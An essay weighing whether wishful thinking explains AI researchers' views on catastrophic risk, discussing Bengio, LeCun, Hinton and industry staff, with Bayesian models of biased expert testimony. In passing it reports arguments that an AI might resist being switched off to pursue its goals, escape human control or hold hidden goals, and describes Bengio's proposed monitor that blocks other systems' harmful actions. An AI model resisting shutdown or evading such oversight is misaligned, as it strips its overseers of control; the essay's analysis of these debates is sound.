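1. Bengio dismissed catastrophic AI risk largely because he wanted to feel good about his work.
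2. Unworried researchers today want the same thing.
3. So this wish probably explains why they dismiss the risk too.
4. A judgement that comes from a wish is weaker evidence than one that comes from weighing the facts.
5. So other people should give less weight to what unworried researchers conclude.

The claim about Bengio is open to doubt, since he may be wrong about his own motives and his forecast explains much of what he believed. The argument could instead rest on the experiments on threatened shocks and losses, which show that unwelcome possibilities bias judgement whether or not they biased his. But then his confession adds only a vivid example of a bias psychologists had already found in well over a thousand other people. One case also cannot show how common the error is among AI researchers.

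### Whether unworried researchers have the same motives

Almost anyone who has spent a career on AI would like to think their work did some good, but unworried researchers differ a lot in what they stand to lose. Michael Jordan considers superintelligence a science-fiction term, so he is hardly protecting a hope of building it. He and others like him can still take pride in the field they built, but Bengio and Hinton had at least as much reason for pride, and they now warn of catastrophe. A wish that nearly everyone in the field shares cannot by itself explain why some researchers are worried and others are not.

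LeCun is the obvious test case. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and, like them, worked on neural networks through the decades when they were unfashionable. If wanting to feel good about such a career can keep a researcher from seeing the danger, it could be affecting LeCun too, and he might be where Bengio was in 2019. But Bengio was unworried then mainly because human-level AI seemed far away. LeCun has several reasons, and most of them would still apply if he expected human-level AI sooner.

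In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, though he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but no system can do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun therefore wants machines to learn abstract descriptions that leave out whatever they cannot predict, as a physicist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than its individual molecules. A machine could then use these descriptions as a "world model" to work out what its actions would lead to.

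He has kept to this view since leaving Meta. At the VivaTech conference he granted that language models are superhuman at translation and some programming, but said "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* in May 2026 that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" and that researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. By the end of 2026 the remark about reasoning is hard to defend for mathematics and programming, but his argument about the physical world does not depend on it.

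LeCun also has reasons to think that very intelligent machines would be safe. He told TIME in 2023 that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate, and that people want to dominate because they evolved in hierarchical social groups. Orangutans, he said, are clever but not social, and don't want to dominate anyone. He would build objectives into an AI system so that it could not produce any output that violated them, and he compared choosing these objectives to designing laws for people. He expects engineers to make AI safe through long refinement, as they did with jet airliners. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died during that process. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that even if AI systems become better scientists than people, "we will still be their boss", much as a professor can direct a cleverer student.

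Bengio answered arguments like these in his 2024 essay. He wrote that a machine could resist people without any urge to dominate, because staying switched on helps it reach almost any goal. He also thinks laws are a discouraging model for limits on AI, since teams of lawyers already find ways to obey the letter of a law and defeat its purpose. A superintelligent system would be better at this than any legal team, so limits on its behaviour would protect people only if they had no loopholes. Bengio's argument seems stronger on this point, because LeCun has not explained how to write such limits, but readers can judge that without knowing what either man wants to believe.

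While LeCun worked for Meta, he told TIME that "there's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent", and added that the job also let him see what really drove the company's decisions. Bengio has made no admission as frank about an opinion he held at the time. If LeCun's job had kept him unworried, he might have grown more worried after he left, but in October 2026 he was still calling an AI takeover science fiction. His departure also suggests some independence, since he left partly because Meta had pulled his laboratory into short-term projects and was talking of restricting publication.

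Leaving Meta removed only one of LeCun's stakes, and he has since acquired another as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end. He already held that belief in 2023, so the company cannot have caused it, but his role there may make it harder to give up. More importantly, LeCun is still trying to build machines as intelligent as people, so he still has the reason Bengio had for hoping that such machines will be harmless. It suits him to believe that the rest of the industry is taking the wrong approach and that his own is safe, though both beliefs may be true.

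LeCun therefore fits the claim that unworried researchers have a motive like Bengio's. But he is a weaker example of someone repeating Bengio's mistake, because he has publicly discussed the danger for years and can explain why he rejects it.

### When a motive is enough to discount an opinion

People can have a motive and still reason well. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when it is fair to discount someone's opinion because they are biased. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man next to you thinks the opposite. Then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably ignore his opinion, because parents tend to overrate their children.

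Ballantyne then changes the example so that the father is a professional judge of such contests, specially trained not to favour his own students. Now it is much less clear that you should ignore him. To discount someone's opinion because of a stake they have, you need reason to think that they have it, that it tends to distort judgements of this kind, and that nothing offsets it. Ballantyne adds that you must have searched for something that offsets it, because people rarely do this for those who disagree with them.

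LeCun could answer that scientific practice guards against motivated reasoning. He says that researchers should publish because otherwise "you can fool yourself", and that peer review, though imperfect, helps prevent this. Peer review probably does help with his claims about what language models can learn from video, which other laboratories can test, but it helps less with his confidence that people will stay in charge of superintelligence, because nobody can test that yet.

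Worried people sometimes skip this search and infer the bias from the opinion itself. They reason that the danger is obvious and that unworried experts are clever and well informed, so only bias can explain why these experts deny it. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic, because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, however much better informed. The inference may be fair with members of the Flat Earth Society, who have seen the photographs from space. The evidence about superintelligence is much less compelling, because it concerns machines that do not exist.

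People also argue that they have looked for bias in themselves and found none, so their opponents must be the biased ones. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended discounting some of his colleagues' opinions partly by arguing that he knows himself better than they know themselves, though he admitted that he risked sounding "like a bit of a jerk". But the experiments on the bias blind spot show that almost anyone who looks inward for bias finds little of it. *Bias Defended* argues that an unbiased believer is still generally in a stronger position than a biased one to hold firm when others disagree. This may be right, but it helps only people who can tell whether they are biased.

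LeCun has used the same kind of argument. He told Axios that people should not listen to the chief executives of AI companies, because those executives gain from making their products seem more powerful than they are. That is a fair reason for caution, but LeCun chairs an AI company too. Ballantyne warns that accusing others of a bias does not protect the accuser's own view if the accuser is subject to the same bias.

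It is also easy to make up a motive for someone. The forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* grants that there are rational arguments for being unworried, then describes invented people who have other reasons. One, a machine-learning scientist called Joep, denies the danger because his cold mother taught him to cope with pain by denying it. Critics could tell a similar story about any real scientist, and it would sound plausible whether or not it was true. Ballantyne cites experiments in which people overestimated how biased others were.

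It is more reasonable to infer that a motive has shaped beliefs within a group than to infer it about one person. Wishes affect beliefs most when the evidence leaves many answers open, as it does with superintelligence, so having a stake in the answer has probably swayed some of the many researchers who share it. This does not show that it has swayed most of them, or LeCun in particular. To show that it has swayed LeCun, a critic would need evidence of how he treats unwelcome arguments, such as whether he holds them to a stricter standard than welcome ones.

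### Why explaining a belief does not refute it

Even if some researchers are unworried only because they want to be, that would not show that AI is dangerous. Rejecting a claim as false because of how someone came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. A belief formed for bad reasons can still be true, just as a student who guesses an answer in an exam may guess correctly.

The writer C. S. Lewis called a common form of this mistake "Bulverism" in an essay from the 1940s. He imagined a boy named Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that his father says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent and can just assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain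 why he made the mistake. If a man thinks he has a large bank balance and you suspect wishful thinking, Lewis wrote, you should work through the sum yourself instead of studying the man's psychology.

Worried people have made this objection in their own defence. After the web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared belief in superintelligence to a religion, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a reply. MIRI granted that people are biased but denied that facts about psychology can settle a question about technology. It noted that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, yet anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. It added that once people have heard the argument for a claim, they need not put much weight on who is making it. Anyone who accepts this defence of Yudkowsky has to accept it for LeCun too.

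Lewis's example also shows the limits of his objection. You can check the sum only if you can see the accounts. If you have only the man's word for his balance, it matters a great deal whether he tends to believe what he wishes were true. Most people are in this position with AI, because they cannot judge whether a world model with built-in limits would be safe and have to rely partly on what experts conclude.

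Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable someone's reasoning is, rather than about the question they reasoned about. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient and prescribes a treatment. A nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor has learned nothing new about the patient, and his diagnosis may well be right, but he should become less confident and check his reasoning again.

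In a second, sharper example, you solve an easy logic puzzle and then learn that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80 percent of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly normal. Even if your answer follows from the premises and you are one of the 20 percent who are immune, you would be foolish to bet heavily on it. Christensen thinks you have to set aside your reasons, at least to some extent, even if they are good, because you can no longer trust yourself to judge them.

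After learning about the drug, a friend who drank no coffee and can see that your solution is correct still has no reason to doubt it. Someone who cannot follow the puzzle and has only your word for the answer should trust it less. Similarly, evidence that a wish affects unworried researchers should make those researchers, and anyone who relies on their word, less confident. It matters much less to people who have checked the arguments themselves.

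Christensen also argues that a reason for discounting an opinion must not depend on the question in dispute. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (Christensen, 2014), he compares the music contest with a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide the same bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither may conclude that the other made the mistake just because their answers differ. Likewise, a worried researcher may cite LeCun's career or company as a reason to be cautious about his opinion, but not the claim that he is wrong about AI.

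A rule like this also favours listening to LeCun. Christensen notes that philosophers who oppose him on one question are often his allies on another, so he cannot plausibly think that the honest and careful ones always agree with him. Bengio and Hinton are in much the same position. They sided with LeCun against most of their field over neural networks and were right, which gives them a reason to respect his judgement that does not depend on his views on AI risk.

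### How large the discount should be

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much weight a biased opinion deserves. Suppose an unbiased expert would say "no worry" with probability 0.3 if the risk is real and 0.9 if it is not. That verdict is three times as likely if there is no risk, a likelihood ratio of 3 against the risk. Someone who had put the chance that the risk is real at 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) should lower it to about 3.6 percent (odds of 1 to 27).

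Now suppose half of all experts would say "no worry" whatever the evidence. If the risk is real, the probability that a randomly chosen expert says "no worry" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.65. If the risk is not real, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.95. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.46, so hearing "no worry" lowers a 10 percent chance that the risk is real only to 7.1 percent.

| Share of experts who say "no worry" regardless | Probability of "no worry" if the risk is real | Probability of "no worry" if it is not | Likelihood ratio against the risk | A 10% chance becomes |
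|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.6% |
| A quarter | 0.475 | 0.925 | 1.95 | 5.4% |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 7.1% |
| Nine in ten | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 9.5% |

This kind of bias makes an expert's "no worry" less informative, but it doesn't make it a reason for alarm. Even if nine in ten experts ignore the evidence, hearing an expert say "no worry" is still a very slight reason to worry less. It would be a reason to worry more only if experts were more likely to say it when the risk was real. That could happen if a more serious danger made denial more tempting, but nothing in Bengio's confession suggests it.

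Assuming that half of experts ignore the evidence is also quite harsh. In the experiments with shocks and losses, people were about 2.6 times as likely to call a pattern harmless when it was harmless as when it was not. Unbiased people with the same average accuracy would have been about 2.8 times as likely. The effect on researchers could be larger, because a career is a much bigger stake than a mild shock and the evidence about AI is harder to read than a striped pattern. But the only direct measurements imply a much smaller discount than the example does.

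The model also shows why people who are sure of the danger see so much bias in others. Suppose again that half of all experts are biased. If someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real, hearing an expert say "no worry" raises the probability that this expert is biased from 50 to only 54 percent. For someone who starts at 90 percent, the same words raise it to 74 percent. Both calculations are correct, but most of the second person's added suspicion comes from what they already believed about AI.

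In this model, bias does not weaken warnings as evidence. An unbiased expert gives a warning with a probability of 0.7 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it is not, a ratio of 7. The biased experts never give one, which halves both probabilities and leaves the ratio at 7. A single warning then outweighs five experts who say "no worry", whereas without bias two such experts would outweigh one warning. The model assumes that there are no people who would give a warning whatever the evidence. If there were some, this large advantage for the worried side would shrink.

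All these figures are for an opinion stated without reasons, as when a newspaper reports that an expert is not worried. When an expert gives reasons, readers who can follow them should judge them separately, because a bad motive does not make the reasons worse. The discount therefore applies more to a signature or a headline than to LeCun's argument about orangutans, which anyone can think through.

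### Whether a convert deserves extra weight

If Aksel's father had said that Kirsten played better, his opinion would have deserved more weight than a stranger's, because he would have been saying something he didn't want to be true. Bengio's change of mind in early 2023 deserves to be taken seriously for a similar reason. He wanted to feel good about his work and hoped someone would reassure him, but he still concluded that the danger was real. The simple model leaves out this kind of evidence because its biased experts never give warnings.

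But converts' warnings carry extra weight because they go against what the converts wanted to believe, not because the converts were once wrong. Stuart Russell also made his career in AI, so he too had an interest in thinking well of the field. He warned that AI might escape human control years before Bengio did, and he didn't need ChatGPT to convince him. If anything, a convert has a slightly worse record on the question than someone who was worried earlier for good reasons.

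Confessing to a past bias does not remove present ones. Ballantyne describes research on how people try to correct their biases, and the findings are discouraging even for psychologists who know the subject well. To correct a bias, people have to notice it, know how strongly and in which direction it pushes them, and be able and willing to adjust. Arguing against your own first opinion is one of the better techniques, but people who try too hard to do this can end up more certain that they were right. Bengio may be more alert than most people to reassuring arguments, but that does not protect him from overestimating the risk.

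The public also hears from an unusual selection of scientists. Ballantyne mentions a juror who may give expert witnesses less weight, even if each of them is honest, because the juror knows that a lawyer chose them. Journalists and campaigners choose whom to quote as well. A pioneer who turns against his own invention makes a better story than a researcher whose views haven't changed since 2019. Someone who studied the risk and became less worried would probably attract less attention than Bengio. Most scientists who lose confidence in one of their own findings never say so publicly, so some researchers may have become more or less worried about AI without telling anyone. A few famous conversions show that informed people can come to take the risk seriously, but they don't show how many of the people who looked into it did.

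Bengio's and Hinton's confessions are only partly independent evidence. Bengio told TIME that they had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other, which is some evidence that they judged separately. But they were reacting to the same few AI systems after decades in the same small field, and Hinton's argument about digital machines later gave Bengio a further reason to worry. If both misread what ChatGPT implied, they might well have made the same mistake.

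In the simple model, one warning raises a 10 percent chance to 44 percent, and two independent warnings raise it to 84 percent. If the second expert just follows the first one half the time, the two warnings together raise it to only 55 percent. These numbers illustrate that a second opinion adds much less when it partly repeats the first, but they are not estimates of the real risk.

A convert's story may also affect people in ways that have little to do with its value as evidence. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, tested this with videos of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later defended them. They showed 727 American adults one of three extracts from a talk he gave in 2013. In one, he only argued for the crops. In another, he described his old beliefs, called them myths, and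 said what he believed now. In the third and longest, he also explained that he had changed his mind because he realised his campaign ignored science while his work on climate change relied on it.

People rated Lynas's arguments as stronger in the videos about his conversion, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate him as clearly more credible in either video. Those who found the arguments stronger were also more favourable to the crops. Adding an explanation of why he changed his mind made no further difference to how strong his arguments seemed.

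The experiment has several weaknesses. Lyons and colleagues asked about attitudes to the crops before they asked about the arguments, so people who already liked the crops may have rated the arguments more highly. More than half of those who saw the plain version also said that Lynas had changed his mind, which makes the versions harder to compare. The conversion videos stated the opposing claims and rejected them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where Lyons had worked, says this two-sided form made them more effective, but a speaker who had never changed his mind could use it too. Few of the viewers knew much about the subject, and Lynas was moving from worry to reassurance, while Bengio moved the other way.

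If the result holds for AI, a conversion story may make an argument seem stronger without improving it. Lynas made the same four points in favour of the crops in every video. Bengio adds newer evidence to what Russell wrote in 2019, and that evidence deserves weight. But if someone was unmoved by the argument about losing control in Russell's book and is convinced by the same argument from Bengio, they may be responding to how Bengio tells it.

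## Motives that favour alarm, and motives for building despite it

People who are unworried about AI risk also explain their opponents' views by motive. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Bengio that he found it frustrating and unpersuasive when critics say people like the two of them have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work is important. He admitted that he is tempted to explain his own opponents in the same way. If wanting to feel good about one's work is a reason for caution about LeCun's views, it is also a reason for caution about Bengio's.

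### What worried researchers might gain

Some critics suspect that AI companies profit from alarm, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long warning about AI, which Quartz said "also reads as a positioning statement". Amodei does have a commercial interest, but Quartz's comment gives no evidence about how he came to believe what he wrote.

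LeCun complains that such executives gain from making their products seem powerful, but he told Forlini in October that their talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two claims fit badly together, though a company could gain from seeming powerful and still lose from seeming deadly. If LeCun is right that talk of extinction is bad marketing, executives who talk about it are speaking against their commercial interest, which makes it more likely that they mean it.

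Jacob Coxon is a better test of the money motive. The researcher resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left after four months, two months before he would have received any of his equity in the company. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would probably reduce the value of that equity. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says the fear inside the companies is "not a marketing stunt" and that executives often tone it down for the press.

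Coxon did become famous. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post written five days later, reports that his first message had 169 million views and that the *Wall Street Journal* had an interview ready 18 minutes before he posted it. He clearly wanted attention, but so would a person who sincerely believed the warning. He could hardly have expected this much, since a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million.

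Researchers outside the companies also need money. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer kinds of AI. By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. According to Goldman, LawZero's backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which both fund work on existential risk. If Bengio decided that the danger was small, LawZero would lose much of its purpose and probably some of its donors. But he had changed his mind two years before he founded it, so its funding could at most have made his worry harder to give up. LeCun's company has a similar effect on his belief that the danger is small.

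For younger researchers, financial incentives mostly favour building more capable systems. Bengio says that safety work pays less, and that many of his students agree AI is dangerous but worry about their careers and salaries.

A sense of mission is harder to assess. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. He said its followers in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia", and he called Amodei "deluded". As evidence, he pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two philanthropies close to the movement. Amodei denies being a follower. Karnofsky's career suggests which arguments Amodei has heard, but it doesn't show why he accepts them.

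People who believe they are helping to save the world may well resist the idea that it is not in danger. But the belief does not seem comfortable. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Their distress is good evidence that they are sincere, though not that they are right. They may still have a motive to keep the belief, because people can find meaning in a frightening one.

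An inventor might also be attracted to danger because it makes the invention more important. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* summarises Alex Reisner's report for The Atlantic from NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Reisner found that prominent researchers talked in grand terms about future dangers and overlooked ordinary ones. Bengio, for example, worried that powerful AI could be used to sway public opinion but did not mention that fake videos already do so. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who gave a keynote there, said she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

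These observations are about what researchers choose to discuss. Bengio told Reisner that a catastrophe may be three to twenty years away, and someone who believes that would talk about it more than about fake videos, whether or not they were vain. A scientist who wants to have changed the world can just as easily expect AI to cure diseases as to cause a catastrophe. LeCun expects machines to match people in every domain and sees no catastrophe coming. Wanting to matter could therefore lead researchers to expect powerful AI, but it does not explain why only some of them expect it to be dangerous.

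### What Whittaker and LeCun say about Hinton

Meredith Whittaker accused Hinton of seeking atonement the week he announced he was leaving Google. Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had worked at Google and organised protests there against a contract to build machine vision for military drones. In a 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he was enjoying the "glow" of his penitence.

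Whittaker complained that Hinton had not supported colleagues when speaking up was risky. She says Google forced her out in 2019, though the company says she chose to leave. In 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, who had refused to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised people. Whittaker saw no sign of Hinton at the protests or after the dismissals. Hinton did not respond to the magazine, but he had told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. Whittaker replied that this is true "if personal ease is your metric".

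If Whittaker's account is right, Hinton was slow to help people who took larger risks than he did, and he later got more credit. That is a fair criticism of his conduct, but it does not show that he fears AI because he wants forgiveness. People want to atone only if they already think they have done harm, so a wish to atone could strengthen his belief in the danger but could hardly have created it. Hinton also says repeatedly that he does not feel guilty, which would be odd for someone seeking forgiveness.

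Whittaker suggested another motive after Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. She imagined him reasoning that present harms do not threaten a rich man with investments in AI, but that superintelligence would threaten the power of men like him. This may explain why some people find one danger more vivid than another. But she was guessing at his thoughts, and a man with such investments would also have reason to hope that AI is safe.

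She had separate reasons for doubting the danger. She saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and she said people can still unplug the servers. She compared the fear to children telling ghost stories until everybody is terrified. She also thought talk of the danger distracts people from the few corporations that control the technology.

Her argument about consciousness doesn't address the main worry, because a system could resist people to achieve a goal without feeling anything. Unplugging the servers works only if people notice the problem in time and still control the machines. Her point about corporations is much stronger, and it could be true even if Hinton is right. Bengio now partly agrees with it, and told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than AI escaping control.

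LeCun made his criticism in May 2026, when he said that Hinton had wanted to declare victory, retire and give talks about the danger. He was speaking to the investor Jacob Effron, who hosts the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in the episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). The episode's full title also includes the phrase "Why Hinton is Wrong".

Hinton did retire, and he does give talks about the danger. This fits LeCun's story that Hinton wanted to declare victory and enjoy his retirement, but it also fits Hinton's own explanation in 2023, that he was frightened and left his job to say so. LeCun's story is also better at explaining why Hinton would believe neural networks have succeeded than why he would believe they may kill people, since he could have declared victory by giving talks about their use in medicine.

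Hinton argues that digital machines can share what they learn much faster than people can, and neither critic's account of his character affects that argument. In the same episode, LeCun explains why he thinks language models are "intrinsically unsafe", so he and Hinton agree about more than LeCun's remark suggests. They disagree about whether engineers can replace these models with something people will control, and Hinton's plans for retirement have no bearing on that question.

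### Whether Bengio exchanged one motive for another

Bengio says that love for his children overcame his wish to feel good about his work. A critic could reply that he has replaced one emotional motive with another, and now believes in the danger because he loves his family.

But an emotion can make people look into a question without deciding the answer. A father who smells smoke at night checks the children's room because he loves them, but his love doesn't affect whether he finds a fire. Love played the same part for Bengio, who says in his 2025 talk that it led him to take the safety arguments seriously.

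This defence works only if Bengio judged the evidence fairly once he looked. In Kunda's terms, his love for his children gave him a reason to be accurate, since a father gains nothing from falsely believing that they are in danger. If he wanted any answer, it was that they were safe, and he says he did hope for reassurance. In the electric-shock experiments, people who faced a threat tended to see the harmless pattern. Wishful thinking of that kind would have made Bengio less worried.

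Love could still have biased him towards alarm in another way. For a parent, missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, so a loving parent may accept weak evidence of danger. This is sensible when deciding what to do, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. A parent can reasonably leave the house with his children even if the chance of fire is small.

Bengio mostly separates the question of how likely catastrophe is from the question of whether precaution is justified. He told Wiblin that he finds even a 1 percent chance of something going very badly wrong unacceptable. He also declines to estimate the probability of catastrophe, because he thinks there are no data from which to calculate it. If love has made catastrophe seem likelier to him than it is, his case for precaution can still hold unless the true probability is tiny, but his judgement of the danger's likelihood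 would deserve less trust.

### His confidence in his own safety method

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to solve the problem. Now he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals, because of his own research at LawZero. This belief suits him well, since it makes his grandchild's future look safer and his own work valuable.

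Bengio calls the method Scientist AI. Companies train language models to predict what people would write and then to produce answers people approve of. He instead wants to train a system to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would mark most sentences only as things somebody said, and a small number, such as mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs, as facts. If many people in the data said the Earth was flat, the system would have to explain why they said so, and the best explanation might be that they share a false belief.

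Such a system would make predictions without any preference about their consequences, as a climate model does. Developers could use it to estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. Bengio hopes to turn the predictor into an agent later. He says his mathematics shows that, under certain training conditions, the system would have a vanishingly small chance of achieving any harmful goal that is too difficult for an untrained network to reach by luck.

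The order of events counts in his favour. He already wanted the method to work when he presented it in April 2025, but he said then that it was "not obvious we can do that". He attributes his later confidence to about eight months of mathematical work. He also acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, and that developers lose it if they only retrain an existing model instead of starting from scratch. He now worries more about dictatorship, so he has not become optimistic in general.

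Other signs are less reassuring. In April 2026 Bengio had not yet published the mathematics. According to Goldman, he admits that few researchers who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism. He expects the method to be safer, to cost about the same to train and probably to make AI more capable. These are uncertain questions about his own project, and it would be lucky if all the answers were so favourable. When Wiblin said that the companies would surely be investing in the method if it made AI more capable, Bengio answered that they do not really understand it and are too absorbed in competing with one another. He may be right, but inventors tend to give such explanations when nobody takes up their invention.

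Bengio plans experiments that could prove him wrong. His team would train models with the new method and check whether they deceive less without becoming less capable. He has already found that most freely available models score worse on standard tests after almost any further training, and he suspects their makers trained them too closely to the tests. If so, a lower score would not count against his method. But that explanation would also suit him if the method did make models less capable. A fair test would give an identical model the same amount of ordinary training and compare the two.

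His confidence is therefore a better test of his judgement than his confession about his state of mind in 2019, which nobody can now observe. Mathematicians with no connection to LawZero can check the proof, and other laboratories can repeat the experiments. If the results are poor, his response will show whether he has learned to give up a belief that makes him feel good about his work.

### Sharing the worry and building anyway

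Many people who build advanced AI share Bengio's worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's warning by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. paddo quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10% within the next decade". A few days later Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He had just published an essay calling for a more careful pace, which he said "does not mean halting model training".

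Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they must build the technology themselves. Bengio gives a similar account of the companies' reasoning, in which a company that put safety first would hold back a dangerous model, fall behind and become irrelevant. He told Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic therefore think they can do good only by staying at the frontier. He considers this rational for each company, although the result is bad for everyone.

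Bengio thinks that people in these companies, too, want to see their work as beneficial, and that this biases them. He told Wiblin that any organisation develops groupthink, and that people in a company building AI will be a little too confident that their safety methods will work. Wiblin objected that the companies' technical reports do not sound very confident, and Bengio conceded that the companies' messages are contradictory.

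Unlike Bengio in 2019, people who put the risk of extinction above 10 percent are not dismissing it. If wishful thinking distorts their reasoning, it more likely affects their belief that the world is safer with them in the race. That belief lets them build a technology they fear and still feel good about themselves. It resembles Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done his work, with the added claim that somebody else would do it worse.

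This may be true, but it depends on how careful the other companies would be without Anthropic, and on whether Anthropic's presence makes them more careful or only makes them hurry. The evidence on both questions is uncertain enough that people's wishes can influence their answers. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead.

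Joseph Rotblat stopped working on the atomic bomb when fear of a German bomb no longer justified it. People at AI companies could show they reason the same way by saying in advance what would make them stop, such as an agreement among competitors or evidence that their own work was speeding up the race.

None of these statements by company staff is a confession like Bengio's. Hubinger and Amodei spoke frankly about the danger, but not about any wish that might affect their judgement. Coxon was describing his colleagues. LeCun came closer to one when he said, while still at Meta, that his job influenced his opinion to some extent.

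The opposite confession would come from someone who had become less worried and now thought that their old alarm had made them feel important or virtuous. Bengio partly fits this description, because he is less worried about losing control of AI than he was in 2023. But he attributes the change to new mathematics and does not say that despair had misled him.

Fewer researchers are likely to admit that motivated reasoning made them alarmed than to admit that it made them dismiss the risk, even if both errors are common. ChatGPT showed researchers that their forecasts had been wrong, which gave them a reason to ask why. No event can yet show that a warning about the next twenty years was wrong, so people who are alarmed for bad reasons have had less cause to notice the error.

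### When experts on both sides may be biased

In the simple model of expert opinion, biased experts always said "no worry". The model can also include experts who always warn. Suppose that, whatever the evidence, 30 percent of experts say "no worry" and another 30 percent warn, while the remaining 40 percent judge honestly. As before, an honest expert says "no worry" with probability 0.3 if the risk is real and 0.9 if it is not, and otherwise warns.

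The probability that a randomly chosen expert warns is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.58, if the risk is real, and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.34, if it is not. A warning is therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the risk is real. The probability of "no worry" is 0.42 if the risk is real and 0.66 if it is not, so "no worry" is about 1.6 times as likely if the risk is not real. The other rows of the table change the shares of biased experts.

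| Always say "no worry" | Always warn | Judge honestly | Ratio for "no worry" (against the risk) | Ratio for a warning (for the risk) | A 10% chance after "no worry" | A 10% chance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.6% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 2.7 | 4.9 | 4.0% | 35.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.6% | 15.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 7.4% | 23.2% |
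| 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Bias weakens warnings as evidence more than it weakens reassurance, even when bias in each direction is equally common. Honest experts seldom warn about a risk that is not real, so a few experts who always warn can produce a large share of the false alarms. If 5 percent of experts always warn and another 5 percent never do, the likelihood ratio for a warning falls from 7 to 4.9.

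With 30 percent on each side, one warning and one "no worry" almost cancel out, raising a 10 percent chance to only 10.8 percent. If all the experts were honest, the same two opinions would raise it to about 21 percent. Matching the weight of one honest expert's warning would take four independent warnings from this mixed group, and experts who read one another's work do not give independent warnings.

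Nobody knows the real proportions, and people tend to choose the ones that suit them. A worried reader will easily believe the fourth row of the table, and an unworried reader the fifth. Each could support the choice with true stories about careers, donors and company stock.

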